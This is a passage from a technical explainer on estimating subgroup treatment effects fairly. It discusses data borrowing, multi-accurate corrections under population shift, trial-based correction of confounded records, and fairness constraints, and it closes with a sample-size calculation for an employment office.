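A repair helps only if it addresses the cause of the error. Treating more minority jobseekers would fix the employment office's noisy estimate for them, but more records of the same kind would not fix the confounded estimate for group B in the drug example. Some methods force the predictions for different groups to be more alike without correcting any error.

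### Borrowing data for a small group

The simplest remedy for scarce data is to treat more people from the group, preferably chosen at random. If that is too expensive, an analyst can use data from other studies.

Yang, Dempsey and Mukherjee (2026), in *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects (CATEs)*, start from a new trial with few people in some combinations of race and sex. Other trials have often published effects for women and for Asian patients, but not for Asian women. The method makes two estimates for every combination. The first uses only the new trial, and the second must agree on average with the published results. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two, in which the second gets less weight the more the two sets of estimates disagree.

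In simulated trials with 500 participants and four subgroups, this cut the total squared error by 38% when the published effects were right for the new trial's population, and did no worse than the new trial alone when those effects were 10% off. However, the total weights each subgroup by its size, so a small subgroup's estimate can get worse while the total improves. The method allows other weights, and equal weights seem better for a fairness audit. The 95% confidence intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the true effect about 93% of the time on average.

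Yang and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the weight-loss drug tirzepatide, borrowing results from trials of semaglutide, a related drug. They found a significantly larger effect in White women than in Asian women, a difference the tirzepatide data alone did not show. Because the intervals are narrow and the borrowed results come from a different drug, the finding is a reason to recruit more Asian women but not yet to treat them differently.

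An organisation with only a small trial may also have many records from before the treatment existed. In *Representation Learning for Sample-Efficient CATE Estimation by Leveraging Multiple Outcomes*, Swaroop, Bhat and colleagues (2026) use such records to compress each person's characteristics into a short summary that predicts many outcomes. They then use the small trial to estimate how the effect varies with that summary. In a simulation with 1,000 characteristics and 100 trial participants, this reduced a standardised measure of error from 3.88 to 0.65. With real pregnancy records and simulated effects, the error fell from over 4.2 to 1.34 with 100 participants, and from 1.70 to about 1.06 with 1,000.

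The old records contain no one who got the treatment, so the summary can omit a characteristic that changes the effect but doesn't predict outcomes without treatment. For example, if majority and minority jobseekers do equally well without a course, the summary may drop group membership, which again pools their gains of 2 and 10 points into one estimate of 2.8. The analyst can add group membership back when estimating the effects, but the trial then needs enough minority participants to show the difference.

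### When the model will be used on different people

Reweighting the training data requires knowing the target population. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, propose a correction that doesn't. It makes the outcome models "multi-accurate", which means that their average error is small for every group in a large collection. For treated people, the condition is

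$$\max_{c \in C}\; \bigl|\,E[\,(Y - f_1(X))\,c(X) \mid T = 1\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

where f₁ is the model of the treated outcome, α is a tolerance, and C is a collection of functions of people's characteristics. A function can simply mark a group, with c(x) equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The same condition applies to untreated people.

The correction works as follows:

1. Split the records in two, and use one part to fit separate outcome models for treated and untreated people.
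2. In the other part, subtract each treated person's predicted outcome from the actual one.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that predicts these errors from people's characteristics. This finds the kinds of people for whom the outcome model is most wrong.
4. If the error it finds is within the tolerance, stop. Otherwise, adjust the predictions to reduce the error, with larger changes where the simple model predicts larger errors, and return to step 2.
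5. Do the same for untreated people, then subtract the corrected untreated prediction from the corrected treated one.

A change of population amounts to giving some people more weight and others less. If C includes the weights that match the training data to the new population, the average error stays small in that population too. These weights can be extreme. Minority jobseekers are 50 of the 4,550 people who took the course, so each would have to count about 36 times as much to represent a population that is 40% minority.

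The definition also protects small groups less than it seems to. If the model understates the employment rate of those 50 people by 6 points, the left-hand side is 6 × 50/4,550, or 0.07 points. The model would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 points. The analyst could set a stricter tolerance for small groups, but for a group of 50 people that tolerance would be smaller than the noise.

Kern and colleagues compared the correction with reweighting in simulations. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effects, averaged over 25 runs. "Shift" means the largest difference they tested between the test population and the training data.

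| Method | 500 training cases, no shift | 500 cases, shift | 5,000 cases, no shift | 5,000 cases, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 15.0 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| T-learner, reweighted | 15.0 | 24.5 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| T-learner, multi-accurate | 23.7 | 22.7 | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| Causal forest | 12.5 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Causal forest, reweighted | 12.5 | 100.2 | 2.6 | 41.0 |

When the population shifted, the multi-accurate T-learner did about as well as the reweighted one, without any information about the new population. But it had 500 extra cases for the correction, which doubled its data in the setting with 500 training cases. With that training size and no shift, the correction made the estimates worse. In a setting not shown in the table, it raised the average error from 19 to 541, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

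Reweighting helped the T-learner but roughly doubled the causal forest's error in the small dataset and quadrupled it in the large one, probably because a few people got most of the weight. With 5,000 cases, an ordinary causal forest beat every corrected model. An organisation with plenty of data may therefore do better by switching methods than by correcting a weak one. It should also check any correction on separate data from each group, because these errors are averages over everyone.

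Neither reweighting nor the multi-accuracy check can make up for a lack of overlap between treated and untreated patients. If the records contain no treated patients over 75, there are none to weight more heavily and no errors for the check to examine.

### Correcting confounded records with a small trial

The same procedure can combine confounded records with a trial. The analyst fits the outcome models to the records, then runs the correction on the trial's participants. In the drug example, the records from group B imply that 44% of patients recover with the drug and 58% without it. A large enough trial in group B would find recovery rates of 60% with the drug and 50% without it. The correction would raise the first prediction by 16 points and lower the second by 8, changing the estimated effect from −14 points to the true value of 10.

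Persson and colleagues' shrunken correction also relies on a trial, but it moves every prediction in a group by the same amount. Kern and colleagues' version can make different corrections within a group if the trial is large enough. Neither method helps a group that the trial left out.

Using the trial alone is sometimes better than combining the two sources. In one set of simulations, Kern and colleagues used 5,000 confounded records and a trial of 500 people. When the trial's participants resembled the target population, a causal forest fitted to the trial alone had an error of 5, compared with 62 for a T-learner fitted to the records and 26 for the same T-learner after correction. When the participants were very different from the target population, the errors were 126, 67 and 16, respectively.

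They also tried the method on the Women's Health Initiative data, to estimate the effect of hormone therapy on blood pressure. When the models used only age and ethnicity, correcting the observational estimates with 250 to 1,500 trial participants improved them. When the models also included smoking, weight and earlier blood pressure, the observational estimates were already good and the correction didn't help. The study provides little evidence about individual ethnic groups, because the errors are averages over all women and a sample of 250 would include only about 17 Black women.

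Kern and colleagues also argue that the correction can protect against unmeasured confounding without a trial if C includes the right weights, although they accept that nobody can verify this from the records. In the drug example, the correction gives no such protection even when C includes every function of the recorded characteristics. Patients in group B all have the same recorded characteristics, so the correction can only make the average prediction for the treated patients match their recorded recovery rate of 44%, and the estimated effect stays at −14.

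### Making the groups' predictions more alike

Kim and Zubizarreta limit how much the average predicted effect may differ between two groups. They choose the model g that minimises

$$E\bigl[(Y(1) - Y(0) - g(X))^2\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bigl|E[g(X) \mid A = 1] - E[g(X) \mid A = 0]\bigr| \le \delta.$$

Doubly robust pseudo-outcomes replace the individual treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody observes. A fairness constraint then limits the gap between the two groups' average predicted effects to at most δ, so the averages must be equal if δ is 0. The analyst can also compare the groups only among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as illness severity.

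In Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation, the average effect is −2 in the low group and +2 in the high group. Setting δ to 0 made the treated and untreated populations more balanced but lowered the average outcome by 0.13, about an eighth of the best rule's gain over treating nobody.

The loss can be larger. A model flexible enough to fit the true effects would satisfy the constraint by adding 2 to every prediction in the low group and subtracting 2 from every prediction in the high group. A rule that treats everyone with a positive prediction would then treat 72% of the low group and 28% of the high group, although the treatment helps 16% of the low group and 84% of the high group. Over half of the low group would get a treatment that harms them, and over half of the high group would miss one that would help. The average outcome would fall by about 0.3 in both groups. If the decision is non-polar,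 meaning that everyone wants the right treatment, this kind of fairness benefits neither group.

Kim and Zubizarreta also applied the method to the COMPAS records, to choose between releasing and detaining defendants. Their rule minimised rearrests and gave no weight to the harm of being in jail. With the constraints set to zero, the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants fell from 32 to 9 points, and the estimated rearrest rate rose from 27% to 34%. That is about a quarter more rearrests, although they call the impact small. The remaining gap illustrates a limitation they acknowledge, which is that a rule based on constrained estimates can still treat the groups differently.

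Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, equalise predicted outcomes instead of predicted effects. They train a neural network to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \delta \times \text{distance between the groups' predicted outcomes}.$$

A larger δ puts more weight on fairness, but according to the paper, too large a value can make the model so inaccurate that the disparity grows again. The paper tests the method on a door-to-door canvassing experiment and a marketing dataset from Ascarza and Israeli's 2022 work on "bias-eliminating adapted trees". Imbalance here measures how unevenly the groups are represented among people with a good outcome.

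| Data and groups compared | Imbalance, no penalty | Imbalance, with penalty | Good outcomes, no penalty | Good outcomes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing, by age | 0.19 | 0.04 | 83% | 83% |
| Marketing, by sex | 0.26 | 0.06 | 60% | 59% |

These are large improvements with almost no downside, but the results come without margins of error. Equal predictions also don't guarantee equal outcomes. In the earlier example, an office has 100 places for two groups of 100 people, and the course raises employment from 50% to 80% in group A and from 30% to 50% in group B. A network that fully equalised the predictions would predict 40% employment without the course and 65% with it for everyone. The office would see no reason to favour either group and might split the places evenly. Group B's employment rate would then still be 25 points below group A's.

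Idan and Li give the example of a coupon for a grocery chain with few shops in Black neighbourhoods. Even if the company sends coupons to equal shares of Black customers and others, Black customers will use them less. Changing the predictions can change who gets a coupon, but only changing the offer would make the coupon more useful to Black customers.

Equalising average predictions across groups can also cause confounding to harm more people. In the drug example, the estimates are 10 for group A and −14 for group B. If the groups are the same size, requiring equal averages gives both an estimate of −2, and the hospital refuses everyone a drug that works. An institution that wants equal treatment rates can apply that constraint to the treatment rule instead of the estimates, so it can still see each group's predicted gain.

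### How many more people should the office treat?

Suppose the employment office wants to reduce the standard error of the minority's estimated effect from 7.3 to 2.5 points. It has records of 950 minority jobseekers who didn't take the course, so the number who did, n₁, must satisfy

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{950}} = 0.025, \qquad \text{so} \quad n_1 = \frac{1}{0.0025 - 1/950} \approx 691.$$

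The office already has 50, so it needs 641 more. The last column below shows how often the office would wrongly refuse the group if the true gain is 10 points and the threshold is 5.

| Additional people treated | Standard error | Chance of wrongly refusing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 points | 25% |
| 50 | 5.3 points | 17% |
| 150 | 3.9 points | 10% |
| 300 | 3.1 points | 5% |
| 641 | 2.5 points | 2% |

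The calculation assumes that the people who take the course are comparable with the 950 who didn't. If caseworkers choose the most motivated applicants, the estimate will be precise but too high. A lottery avoids this problem, but would need 1,600 applicants and 800 places to reach a standard error of 2.5 points from its own data. With only 641 places, the office could hold a lottery among 1,282 applicants. The standard error would be 2.8 points and the chance of wrongly refusing the group about 4%. These drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of an estimate that doesn't depend on how caseworkers choose.
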